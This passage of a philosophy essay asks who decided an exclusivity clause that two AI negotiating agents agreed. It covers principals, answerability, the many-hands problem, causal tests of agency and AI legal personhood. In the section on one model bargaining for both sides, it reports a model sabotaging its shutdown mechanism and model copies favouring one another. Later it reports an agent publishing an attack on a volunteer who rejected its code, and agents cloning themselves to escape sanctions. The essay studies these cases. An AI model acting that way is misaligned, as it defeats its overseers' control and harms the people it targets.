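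To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to show that accepting a range of results in advance can amount to deciding on the one that comes up. The most favourable comparison is a sealed bid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a collector bids $60 for a print and her nearest rival bids $52. She pays $52, a figure she never wrote down and could not have known. She would still sound odd saying that she hadn't decided to pay it, because she knew the procedure, she was willing to pay any price up to $60, and nobody had anything left to decide once the bids were in.

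A standing order to a broker is a less clear case. A client tells her broker to buy 1,000 shares in a company at no more than $60 each, and leaves the timing to him. He waits a week and buys at $52. We would say that the client decided to buy and the broker decided when, so both helped determine the price. But her order covered only the purchase of shares. If the broker had obtained a lower price by promising that she would trade through nobody else for two years, she could fairly say that she never decided that.

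Nobody exercises any judgement in a coin toss once it has started. Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, agree to toss a coin for a restaurant bill, and Ann loses. She can't complain that she never agreed to pay, because she accepted both results before the toss. But neither of them decided that Ann would pay rather than Ben. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein describes a paper in which Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser use the word "choosing" only when a person's preferences between the options determine which one they take. The friends chose to toss a coin, perhaps because it was quick and fair, but no one's preferences determined that Ann would pay.

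Similarly, both firms had accepted the $52 price in advance, along with every other price in the range. The purchasing manager's decision explains why the manufacturer paid a price it found acceptable, but neither manager's decision explains why it paid $52 rather than $47. For most purposes the first question is the important one, and a firm that was willing to pay up to $60 has little reason to disown $52.

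### Who made which choices

Other people besides the manager were behind her agent. *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (Giessler, 2026), a set of student slides, divides control over an agent among three parties. The developer sets its values, abilities and hard limits through training. The operator, the firm that configures and runs the agent, gives it standing instructions in a "system prompt". The user gives it a task. A manufacturer might be its own operator, but suppose this one rents its agent from a company that sells purchasing software.

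The manufacturer was the principal and acted through its purchasing manager. She decided to buy the component, to use an AI agent and to pay no more than $60. She also let the agent sign the contract without showing it to her. That decision mattered more to the exclusivity clause than the price ceiling did. The sales manager made the matching choices for the supplier, including a price floor of $40. It took both managers' limits to set the range of possible prices.

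The software company wrote the system prompt, connected the agent to a signing service and chose which events, if any, would pause the negotiation until a person stepped in. If its prompt included a line such as "concede secondary terms in return for a lower price", its staff came closer to deciding on exclusivity than anyone at the manufacturer did. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the balance of blame might shift if the agents had negligent policies for making or accepting offers. A policy of accepting any unlisted term that lowers the price seems negligent, and here the negligence would be the software company's.

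If the two agents met on an online marketplace, the company that runs it made choices too. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a platform's choice to let agents interact without restrictions as a safety decision that courts could examine in the same way as a developer's choice to leave out content filters.

The developer decided how to train the model, which influenced how readily it makes concessions. There may be more than one developer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that combine one company's base model with a second company's further training and a third's data.

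*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that responsibility for what a model does should extend to "the people whose judgment the model carries". It calls some European Union rules a good start because they trace an action from provider to deployer to overseer and give each the share of responsibility it can bear. That may be right about responsibility, but it would be a stretch to say that the developer decided on this contract. A negotiation teacher influences how students bargain for years but does not decide on their contracts.

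Still, the developer is easy to forget, and some companies may prefer that. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) points out that there can be an incentive to persuade the public that models are agents, because doing so shifts blame from companies and developers to the models.

The party closest to a deal does not always have the most influence over it. The review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a legal test, proposed by Lior, based on a party's involvement, its supervisory power and its ability to control the agent directly. The purchasing manager was the most involved in this purchase, but the software company probably had more direct control, since it could have changed the agent's standing instructions or switched it off.

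None of these people chose exclusivity. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent can take instructions from the system prompt, the user's prompt, text the model itself generated, its tools and other agents. The buyer's agent got the idea of exclusivity from another agent.

### Whether the manager decided on exclusivity

A defender of the view might say that the purchasing manager decided on the clause by leaving the other terms open. Leaving something open can be a decision. A diner who tells the waiter to choose the wine has decided to drink whatever the waiter brings. If the manager had thought, "I only care about the price, so the agent can give way on everything else," her policy would have covered exclusivity, and she would have decided to allow that kind of clause. But she had not thought about other terms at all. Her prompt would have read the same either way, so we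 can't tell from the wording alone whether she decided to leave them open.

Even if the manager could have foreseen that some unlisted term might appear, that doesn't show she decided on this one. Someone who drives to work for 30 years can foresee that she will probably have an accident, but she doesn't decide to have one. An employer who sends a human buyer to negotiate also expects a few surprises, and nobody says the employer chose each of them. Foresight matters to the knowledge condition, so it may help make the manager responsible for the clause. But to have decided on it in advance, she must have been willing to accept such a term, not just aware that one might appear.

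Her ceiling may even be evidence that she decided against the clause. Suppose the second supplier would have sold her the component more cheaply, and exclusivity cost her $10 in lost savings on each unit she bought. Each component then cost her $62 in total, but her agent compared only the $52 paid to the supplier with her $60 ceiling and found nothing wrong. If she meant the ceiling to cover the whole cost of the purchase, which is a natural reading, she had decided against deals like this one. If she had lost only $3 a unit, the deal would have stayed within her limit.

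A person who authorises an AI agent to negotiate may not have decided the deal, because people who authorise a process do not generally decide its result. Two firms that send a dispute to an arbitrator, for example, agree to respect the award, but neither decides what it will be. People who authorise a process usually give up some of their right to object to its result. That is a good reason to hold them to the result, but it doesn't show that they chose it.

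Authorising a process comes closest to deciding its result when a person knows the possible results, is willing to accept any of them, and leaves nothing to anyone else's judgement. The collector at the auction met all three conditions. The purchasing manager met the first two for the price of the component, but she left the exact price to the bargaining. For exclusivity, she met none of the conditions.

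She could have changed this with a different policy. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe presumptions, which tell a person what to do unless particular circumstances come to light. An agent with a presumption against unlisted terms would refuse any such term until someone at the firm approved it. If that agent's contract contained an exclusivity clause, a person would have decided to accept the clause.

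### Kiener's case for an abundance of responsibility

People may be responsible for the exclusivity clause even if none of them decided on it. Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, a great many people are usually responsible, by which he means answerable rather than blameworthy. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not careless and did not foresee what happened. He calls this "strict moral answerability".

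Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every reasonable care runs over a child through bad luck. David Shoemaker, whose theory of answerability is closer to the standard one, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Kiener disagrees. He argues that if the driver dismissed the child's death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents and so harm them further. The driver owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed.

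Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If parents had good reason to take their children to the beach today but didn't, they now have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver likewise had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians. He did all that the duty required, but this did not protect the child, so he now ought to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the child's parents. Kiener thinks that strict answerability best explains what we expect from the driver, though he does not present this argument as a proof.

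He then extends the argument to harms with many contributors. Carol, an engineer, designs software that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and makes a self-driving car speed up. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

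Sara Bernstein holds that a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportional to their causal contribution. She reasons that people are responsible only for the part of an outcome that they cause. Kiener accepts proportionality but rejects this reasoning, because causing part of an outcome is different from partly causing it. If it takes two assassins' bullets to kill a man, each assassin has partly caused the whole death rather than caused a part of it.

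Kiener adds that answerability doesn't come in degrees. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer, and it may be right to ask others first, but that person is still answerable. Since engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users all have duties to guard against crashes, many of them will be answerable when one happens. But he excludes people whose actions had no effect. If Dan's settings cause a car crash that a fault in Carol's backup system would otherwise have caused, only Dan has to answer for it.

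On this account, the purchasing manager is probably answerable for the exclusivity clause, because her instructions contributed to it and her job presumably included protecting the firm from commitments it did not want. The software company and the developer also contributed, and they plausibly had a duty to test how the agent handles terms its user hasn't mentioned. The sales manager contributed as much as anyone but had no duty to protect a customer's freedom to buy elsewhere, so Kiener's argument gives no reason to consider the sales manager answerable.

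The purchasing manager can be answerable even though she has no reasons to give for the clause itself. Kiener does not expect a detailed explanation from everyone who is answerable. The manager can instead say what precautions she took, admit her part in what happened and, if appropriate, apologise.

Kiener's argument is more convincing for road deaths than for contracts. It relies on our sense that walking away from the victim would be callous. Few people would be appalled if the developer took no interest in a manufacturer that had to buy from one supplier for two years. The purchasing manager would be wrong to dismiss the matter in front of her director, but her ordinary duties as an employee are enough to explain why.

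The argument also can't show that people decided on the clause, because Kiener doesn't require intention or fault for someone to be answerable. The lorry driver is answerable for an accident he did not decide to have. If Kiener is right, it is reasonable to say that the people behind the agents must give an account of the deal, but they may not have chosen its terms.

### The problem of many hands

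If many people are responsible, it may be hard to hold any of them to account. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that it was also weakening accountability for computer systems. Leibo and colleagues, citing her, fear that responsibility for autonomous agents may "become so diffuse as to lose its bite".

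*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the problem in the European Union's AI Act, which gives separate duties to the providers of models and the providers of AI systems. The companies that make the tools an agent uses are often neither. Knowledge and control are also scattered, so no participant has a complete view of the risks. In the supply contract, only the purchasing manager knew that her firm might want a second supplier, while the software company knew what its agent would do with an unlisted term. They had enough information to prevent the clause only if they combined what they knew.

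Giessler's slides, citing a 2025 article by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, describe "responsibility evaporation". The user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the system but did not choose the particular act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour. In Giessler's summary, everyone is responsible, "just not enough". Each party to the supply contract could truthfully make such an excuse.

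The usual reply is that responsibility does not shrink when more people share it, as when two people push a car off a cliff. Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener follows, holds that each person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. The same goes for two assassins who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Kiener also cites Alex Kaiserman's principle that people's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about them, the outcome and the relation between the two. If that is right, the purchasing manager is no less responsible just because the software company is also responsible.

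Zimmerman and Kaiserman's reply defeats the objection that each person's share of responsibility is small because there are so many shares. But a person's responsibility may also be slight because their own connection to the outcome is slight. Each assassin meant to kill and fired a bullet that was enough to do so. The manager, the software company and the developer did not intend exclusivity, and nothing that any of them did would have produced it alone. If Kiener is right, a slight connection doesn't rule out answerability, because a contribution and a duty are enough. But blame seems to depend more on what a person intended or neglected, so the objection keeps much of its force there.

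In an earlier paper, *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi draws a related distinction. When a harm is simply the sum of individual wrongs, dividing the blame makes sense, though it may be difficult in practice. Networks of people and programs can also produce good or bad outcomes from actions that were neither good nor bad in themselves. The exclusivity clause seems closer to this second case, since it is not obvious that anyone involved did anything wrong.

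Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsible people is also a problem, because holding all of them to account is not feasible and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. In practice, people are likely to single out whoever is nearest. AIhub's *The Accountability Vacuum* (2026) borrows Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. The purchasing manager is in that position. The director knows her and has her instructions on file, but he may not know which company trained the model.

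In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by volunteering, either before or after it happens. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener now replies that volunteers don't have to, because they were already answerable along with many others. By volunteering, they allow people to demand answers from them without treating them unjustly.

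Some critics will say that a gap remains as long as there is no one to blame, but Kiener answers that a gap exists only where responsibility is needed and missing. No one thinks that someone should be responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, so there is no gap there. Once people reliably answer for the harm their AI systems cause, he doubts that we also need to blame them, unless their answers reveal a fault. His argument is persuasive for a bad supply contract, where the director mainly needs to find out what went wrong and stop it happening again.

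A firm could easily adopt Kiener's proposal by asking someone to agree before each negotiation to answer for whatever its AI agent signs. This would work best if that person could also change the agent's instructions. If the purchasing manager had agreed to this, her director could have asked her about the exclusivity clause without unfairly singling her out, even though she had not decided on it.

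## The view that the AI agents decided

The supplier's agent offered a lower price in return for the exclusivity clause, and the buyer's agent accepted. No person chose the clause. On the view that the AI agents decided, the offer and the acceptance were both decisions, and the managers had only set the limits within which the agents made them.

Someone who holds this view could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the agent made a choice, meaning that it selected one option when nobody had already settled the matter. A stronger claim is that the agent acted for reasons, for example that it accepted $52 because of what accepting would achieve. The strongest is that the agent is morally responsible for the deal and deserves blame if the deal was wrong.

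Choosing, acting for reasons and being morally responsible usually go together in adult humans, but they can occur separately. Software that shuffles a playlist selects the next song, but not for any reason. A fox raids a henhouse for a good reason, but hardly anyone thinks it did wrong. Deciding in the strict sense, which involves forming an intention, seems to require choice and reasons but not moral responsibility. So an AI agent might have decided on the clause even if nobody can sensibly blame it.

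### Agency without blame

Floridi defended a position of this kind with Jeff Sanders in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system qualifies depends on which of its features we observe. In the supply negotiation, someone who reads only the messages sees the buyer's agent adjust its approach as the offers come in, while someone who watches the model's parameters sees no change. Floridi and Sanders held that an agent without a mind can still be accountable for a harm, by which they meant that it can be the source of the harm, and that the right response might be to repair, disconnect or delete the agent. They kept the word "responsible" for those we can praise or blame.

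Christian List reached a similar position in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by comparing AI systems with organisations. On List's account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. A company can have all of these, and so can some machines. Moral responsibility requires more, including the capacity to judge what is permissible and act on that judgement. The buyer's agent could track offers and pursue a low price without considering whether a two-year commitment was fair. Language models can write sensible moral judgements when asked, but those judgements may not guide what they do during a negotiation.

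The more recent *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing an action on that basis, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and dodges threats has a little agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand has none, even if the current carries it along a path similar to the larva's.

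The buyer's agent had most of these capacities to a fair degree. Because its parameters were fixed, it was weak at learning, and the purchasing manager had set its goal. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most AI agents' goals and leave the agents free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. The price of $52 and the exclusivity clause both fell within that freedom.

Whether the agent formed an intention depends on what it takes to have a mental state. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes two approaches. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. If "it wants a low price and thinks the supplier will come down further" predicts the agent's counter-offers well enough, then the agent has that desire and that belief. Representationalists also require something inside the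 model that represents, for example, the $60 ceiling and affects its replies in the right way. Beckmann and Butlin cite recent arguments that models form something like beliefs, desires and even intentions. They think there is enough evidence of mind-like states to justify further investigation, which is a much weaker claim than that the agents had intentions.

Some legal scholars attribute the decision to the AI without waiting for the outcome. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an agent that plans a poetry reading. It chooses a venue, invites people and works around their schedules, and its user never considers most of these choices. They conclude that "the most parsimonious description is that the AI decided". They add that the agent's goals are not a copy of anyone's, since they generalise from several sources that often conflict: its training data, two kinds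 of reward-based training, the provider's and the user's prompts, and its surroundings.

The fact that no human decided doesn't show that the AI did. When a plate breaks, no person decides where the pieces land, but the plate doesn't decide either. Arbel and colleagues could answer that a plate has no goals, and that treating AI agents as decision-makers is the best way to predict and influence them. That is a good reason for legislators to say that agents decide, but a sceptic could say so too and regard it as a useful fiction. To answer the sceptic, we need a way to tell an agent's choice from a mere result.

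### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, since it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

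Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only a tenth of the time, and lets the mouse learn this. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts going left. Because its rule changed with the consequences, the method classifies its movement as a decision.

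The method finds the mouse's goal by cutting causal links. If reaching a square no longer helped the mouse get cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. It would still respond to changes in the cheese's location even if eating cheese led to nothing further, so getting cheese is its goal.

For the supply contract, the test is whether an agent's rule for accepting offers would change if accepting an offer had different effects. Responding differently to different offers is not enough to pass. A simple script that accepts any offer at or below $55 will accept $52 and reject $58, but it follows the same rule in both cases.

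Suppose someone reruns the negotiation many times, adding to the buyer's prompt that a customer will reimburse the manufacturer for the cost of every component plus 10%. A higher price would now be better for the manufacturer. The script would carry on as before. If the buyer's agent stopped pushing the price down, that would be good evidence that it had been pushing for a reason, which was that a low price benefited the manufacturer, and it would pass the test with respect to the $52. If it haggled as hard as ever, its haggling would look more like a habit.

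The same procedure can give a different result for the exclusivity clause. A second set of reruns adds to the prompt that exclusivity would cost $10 a unit in lost savings, enough to take the true cost over the ceiling. If the buyer's agent now refuses the clause, it was capable of weighing it and had accepted it in ignorance. If it still accepts, because it compares only the price with the ceiling, then it decided on the $52 price but did not choose exclusivity. If the supplier's agent stops asking for exclusivity once its prompt explains that the supplier gains nothing from it, then it had originally asked for a reason. So it is quite possible that the supplier's agent decided to seek the clause and the buyer's agent accepted it without deciding on it.

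However, Kenton and colleagues think that most trained systems fail the test once their training is over. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They conclude the same about most systems that learn from rewards and whose policy is then frozen.

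A language model's parameters are frozen too, but people can tell it about new consequences in words, which Kenton and colleagues mention as the easy way to inform a human. A critic might object that the model's policy never changed, since it always had a fixed disposition to haggle less when told such things. But we could say the same of someone who cancels a picnic on hearing the forecast. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. Their test therefore cannot rule out either description, but it would be unfair to use one for people and the other for machines.

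If an agent fails the test, the deciders may have been people. If the buyer's agent gives way on unlisted terms whatever the consequences, then those consequences could have affected its behavior only through its training, which the developer controlled.

Passing the test implies nothing about blame. The mouse passes it.

### One model on both sides

To say that an agent decided, we need some idea of what the agent is. Suppose both firms rented agents built on the same model. The decider on each side might be the model, the running copy of the model, or the role described in that copy's instructions. If it was the model, the same decider acted for both the manufacturer and the supplier.

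The hardware is another candidate, but an unlikely one. According to Beckmann and Butlin, a provider may process successive parts of one conversation in different cities, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once. The chip that produced the buyer's offer of $50 might have produced the supplier's offer of $54 a moment earlier.

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a quasi-agent, which has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and is tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He rejects the view that we talk to the model itself, for three reasons that Beckmann and Butlin summarise. A model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one character. The supply contract illustrates the third reason, because if the model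 were the decider, it would have wanted the price to be both as low and as high as possible.

Beckmann and Butlin favour the running copy over the other candidates Chalmers discusses. They call it the virtual instance, meaning the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Chalmers prefers the whole thread of the conversation. The two views disagree when a provider switches models partway through. Suppose the buyer's software sends routine messages to a cheap model and the closing ones to a better model. On the virtual instance view, one decider opened at $44 and another accepted $52, whereas on the thread view a single decider did both.

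The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a language model lasts long enough to count as the one who decided. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a separate run through the model's parameters. Birch argues that almost nothing connects these runs except the transcript, so the impression of a lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer. As the model processes each token, it stores intermediate results, and later runs retrieve whichever are relevant. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 8 attention heads in each of its 80 layers, so the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these connections to the 100 earlier tokens.

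Birch could answer that the model computes all of these results from the transcript, so they add nothing to what is already implicit in it. Even so, the links can be used to separate the two sides. They run from the buyer's agent's prompt and private notes to its next message, and never from there into the supplier's agent, which receives only the message. If the running copies are deciders, there were two of them, despite their identical parameters. If Birch is right, nothing capable of deciding lasted through the negotiation. Mele treats deciding as momentary, so his account might still allow a decision in the single run that produced the word "accept", but it would be odd to credit that run with a decision when it had done none of the deliberating.

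We could also attribute the decision to the role. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) observes that a language model agent typically consists of a prompt asserting what the agent is, some context and a request for action. At the start, our two copies differed only in their prompts. But a role doesn't fully determine what its holder decides. Another model with the same prompt might have settled at $47 or refused the clause, and a human negotiator could have worked from the same instructions. When a purchasing manager makes a decision, we credit the person rather than the post. The role seems better suited to explaining why each copy pushed in the direction it did than to identifying who decided.

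Training gives many models a stable character, such as that of a helpful assistant, and Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that the individual is this persona. If the persona belongs to the model rather than to one conversation, the same character might have acted on both sides of the contract, which would make the case harder.

One model can bargain on both sides of a deal as long as each copy has only its own side's instructions. Bargaining requires opposed aims and, usually, private information. The two copies had both, since one was trying to pay less and the other to charge more, and neither had access to the other's limit. If a single copy had received both prompts and named a price, it would have been acting more like an arbitrator.

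Arbel and colleagues also think that goals matter more than parameters when we count agents. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a public that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to her sister, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one is useless while the other prospers, and the law should treat them as one agent.

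By this standard, the manufacturer and the supplier had separate agents. But for the logo contract, ClawBank's founder gave both agents the same goal, so it is doubtful whether two parties bargained at all. Kenton and colleagues' method would probably also treat them as one agent, because it assigns all decisions that serve a single goal to a single agent. It does this even when a human and a robot share a goal, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error that future work should fix.

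An agent may also have goals that are not in its prompt. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. The effect of a change in prompt wording is weak evidence for that, but firms have reason to care whether it is true. If copies of a model tend to favour one another, an agent may make a concession more for that reason than because of anything either principal asked for.

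The best argument for naming the model as the decider is the price of $52, which is halfway between the last two offers, $54 and $50. If this model tends to split the difference, that tendency explains the price better than anything peculiar to either copy. But a general tendency to split the difference isn't a decision about components, just as a teacher's influence on how a student negotiates isn't a decision about the student's later deals.

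### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

If the running copies decided, they are very hard to hold to account. Both had stopped running months before the purchasing manager found the exclusivity clause. Leibo and colleagues argue that in such cases we need something "addressable", with a stable name, that others can find, contact and sanction.

Some proponents of this view would rethink personhood. They treat it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers because doing so is useful, and they hold that no fact about consciousness or rationality settles who must have it. A society can also confer only part of the bundle, just as property law can let someone use a piece of land but not sell it. It could likewise let an AI agent make contracts and subject it to sanctions without giving it a vote or believing that it is conscious.

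People who hold this view use ships as their main precedent. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. If nobody defends it, the court can have it seized and sold. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but it did so to recognise what people owe to the river. The ship is a better model for a trading agent because the aim is to enforce the agent's obligations to others.

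The proposal matters most when an agent has no owner. Suppose the supplier's agent pays for its own servers out of its sales and keeps trading after the supplier's owner dies without heirs. The manufacturer pays it $520,000 in advance for 10,000 units at $52 each, and the units never arrive. The manufacturer has no firm to sue, but if the agent were a registered legal person with its own account, a court could at least seize the balance.

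Leibo and colleagues find it insufficient to require a responsible human for every agent, because owners can die, hide behind anonymous companies, or argue that they could not have foreseen what their agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe two options: tying each agent to a legally responsible human, or making the agent a legal person with assets that can satisfy a judgment.

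Arbel and colleagues combine the two in an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans own it and must disclose their ownership, but AI agents run it. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An act counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's digital certificate, and the AI agent in charge can give its subordinates limited permission to use that certificate. If both parties to the supply contract were A-corps, a court would not have to work out which copy had accepted the clause, just as it need not know which clerk stamped a company's letter.

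Registering the agent as a person would settle by convention who is bound by the deal, whatever legal status AI agents have today. Leibo and colleagues would not consider that a defect. They follow the pragmatist William James in setting aside any distinction that makes no practical difference, and they think the question of what an agent truly is makes none. But whether the buyer's agent chose the clause does make a practical difference, and registration would not settle that question. If the agent weighed exclusivity and got the cost wrong, the purchasing manager should give it better information. If it ignored everything except the price, she should forbid unlisted terms.

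### Shifting the blame to a machine

The main objection to AI personhood is that people would use it to avoid blame. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi calls this "responsibility laundering". In his example, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on a software project, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent, which then researched him and published an attack on him. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight. Schiavi argues that if the law made such an agent a person, its harms would be "everyone's problem but nobody's fault", because an agent can simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask forgiveness.

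The objection is strongest against the view that responsibility passes from people to the agent as soon as the agent makes a choice, but the accounts of agency above don't imply that view. Arbel and colleagues point out that when an employee commits a crime at work, the law can hold the employee liable, and also the employer if the employer directed the crime or could easily have prevented it. They want the same for AI agents. The OpenClaw agent may well have chosen to publish the attack, and its owner was still at fault for leaving it unsupervised. But Schiavi is worried about what people will do in practice, and the anonymous owner is evidence that the excuse is tempting even when it is a bad one.

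The remaining objection is that a machine can neither pay nor suffer. Defenders of personhood reply that the law can require the machine to have something to lose. Leibo and colleagues draw on the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave to trade with. The fund also capped the owner's liability. They suggest a digital version that would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance before it can do business.

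Requiring agents to hold capital does much to solve the problem of payment if the sum is large enough. If the ownerless supplier had a deposit of $100,000, the manufacturer would recover that much of its $520,000 and lose the other $420,000. Limiting recovery to the deposit also gives owners a new way to avoid responsibility. An owner could register an agent with a small fund, keep the profits from its good deals and abandon it after a bad one. To prevent this, the required sum would have to grow with the value of the contracts an agent may sign, and owners would have to remain liable for harm they could reasonably have avoided. Arbel and colleagues accept that owners could be held responsible in such cases.

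Punishing an AI agent is more difficult. Sparrow held that punishment requires suffering, and software does not suffer when it forfeits a deposit. Arbel and colleagues answer that deterrence doesn't depend on suffering, because an agent that needs money and computing power to achieve its goals has reason to avoid losing them. In a simulation they built, language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. Chai and Railton compare AI agents to companies, which governments fine and break up although no company has a unified mind.

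A company cannot easily copy itself, but Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sanctioned agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as dishonest directors close a company to escape its debts and open another. They suggest keeping permanent records of which agent created which, and putting new agents descended from a sanctioned one on probation. Without such measures, seizing an agent's deposit would compensate the victim but do little to deter misconduct.

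None of this addresses Schiavi's point about apology and forgiveness. A deposit can cover a loss, but it doesn't give the person who suffered it anyone to explain what happened. Schiavi proposes naming a "human-of-record" for each agent, who authorises a limited range of actions, can stop the agent at any time and answers for what it does. This seems the better arrangement for the invented contract. Both firms exist and can pay, so making their agents legal persons would give the manufacturer nobody better to sue, and it would give each manager an excuse. But if an agent has outlived its owner, there is no human-of-record to name, and a deposit may be all that anyone can recover.

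## The view that the two sides decided together

Naming a human-of-record for each AI agent would make two people answerable for the supply contract, one at each firm. Neither could have made the contract alone. The same would be true without AI. If the sales manager and the purchasing manager had settled on $52 by telephone, each could have offered, accepted or refused a price, but neither could have imposed one on the other.

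On the view that the two sides decided together, both decided on $52. Some people might hold that the two sides formed a single agent that made the decision. Others might hold only that each side did its part, like a couple who decide to marry. Neither partner can decide that alone, but we don't think of the couple as a third person who decides for them.

### Whether two bargainers can be one agent

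A group agent is a collective organised well enough to hold aims and act on them as one. The best-known account comes from *Group Agency*, a 2011 book by Christian List and Philip Pettit. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains, they set out requirements for agency in general and then argue that some groups meet them. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List says an agent must have beliefs, goals and the ability to act on both, the same three conditions he later applied to AI systems. Even a thermostat meets these conditions, with its temperature reading, its target temperature and its switch. Firms, courts and states meet them more fully. A crowd of pedestrians who accidentally cause a stampede does not, because the crowd as a whole has no beliefs or goals.

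A court differs from a crowd because it has a procedure, and the procedure can produce a decision that none of its members would have made. In List's example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so each would find him not liable. If the court votes on each condition separately, it affirms all three by two votes to one and must find him liable. It is natural to attribute this decision to the court, since no judge made it.

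The two AI agents also have something like a procedure, because an offer becomes a contract when the other side accepts it. They also share a transcript that records the state of the talks. Their opposed interests don't rule out a group agent, since judges and company directors disagree too. But a company has aims that outlast its directors' quarrel over a dividend. The buyer's agent was bargaining for a low price and the supplier's agent for a high one, and the pair had no aim left once they had signed.

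Both sides wanted a deal, but a shared aim does not make them an organisation. Two motorists who meet at a narrow bridge both want to avoid a crash, and they can do so with a wave of the hand. List treats cases like carrying furniture downstairs together as joint action, in which the agents are still the individuals. A bargain seems to be at most a joint action of this kind.

Even if the pair were a group agent, that alone would not make it fit to bear responsibility. List also requires a group agent to be capable of moral judgement, have access to the relevant information and have control over its choices. Exchanging offers gave the pair no way to consider whether exclusivity was fair to the manufacturer.

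Each firm on its own is a much better candidate for having decided. The manufacturer is a group agent by List's standards. But List adds that an agent controls what it does only if its intentional state makes the difference, which rules out an uncontrollable reflex or spasm. The manufacturer wanted components for less than $60, and this made the difference to whether it bought them. Nothing it wanted or believed seems to have made the difference to whether it gave up its other suppliers, as the exclusivity clause required. By this standard, the manufacturer doesn't seem to have decided on that clause, though it may sound odd to say so about its own contract.

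A critic could reply that the manufacturer had made the AI agent part of its decision-making procedure, as a court adopts a voting rule, and that whatever the procedure produced was the manufacturer's decision. This would be a good reply if the manufacturer had set up its agent to weigh terms of that kind, but it is weaker here because nobody at the manufacturer had considered how the agent would handle them.

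### Predicting the pair as one agent

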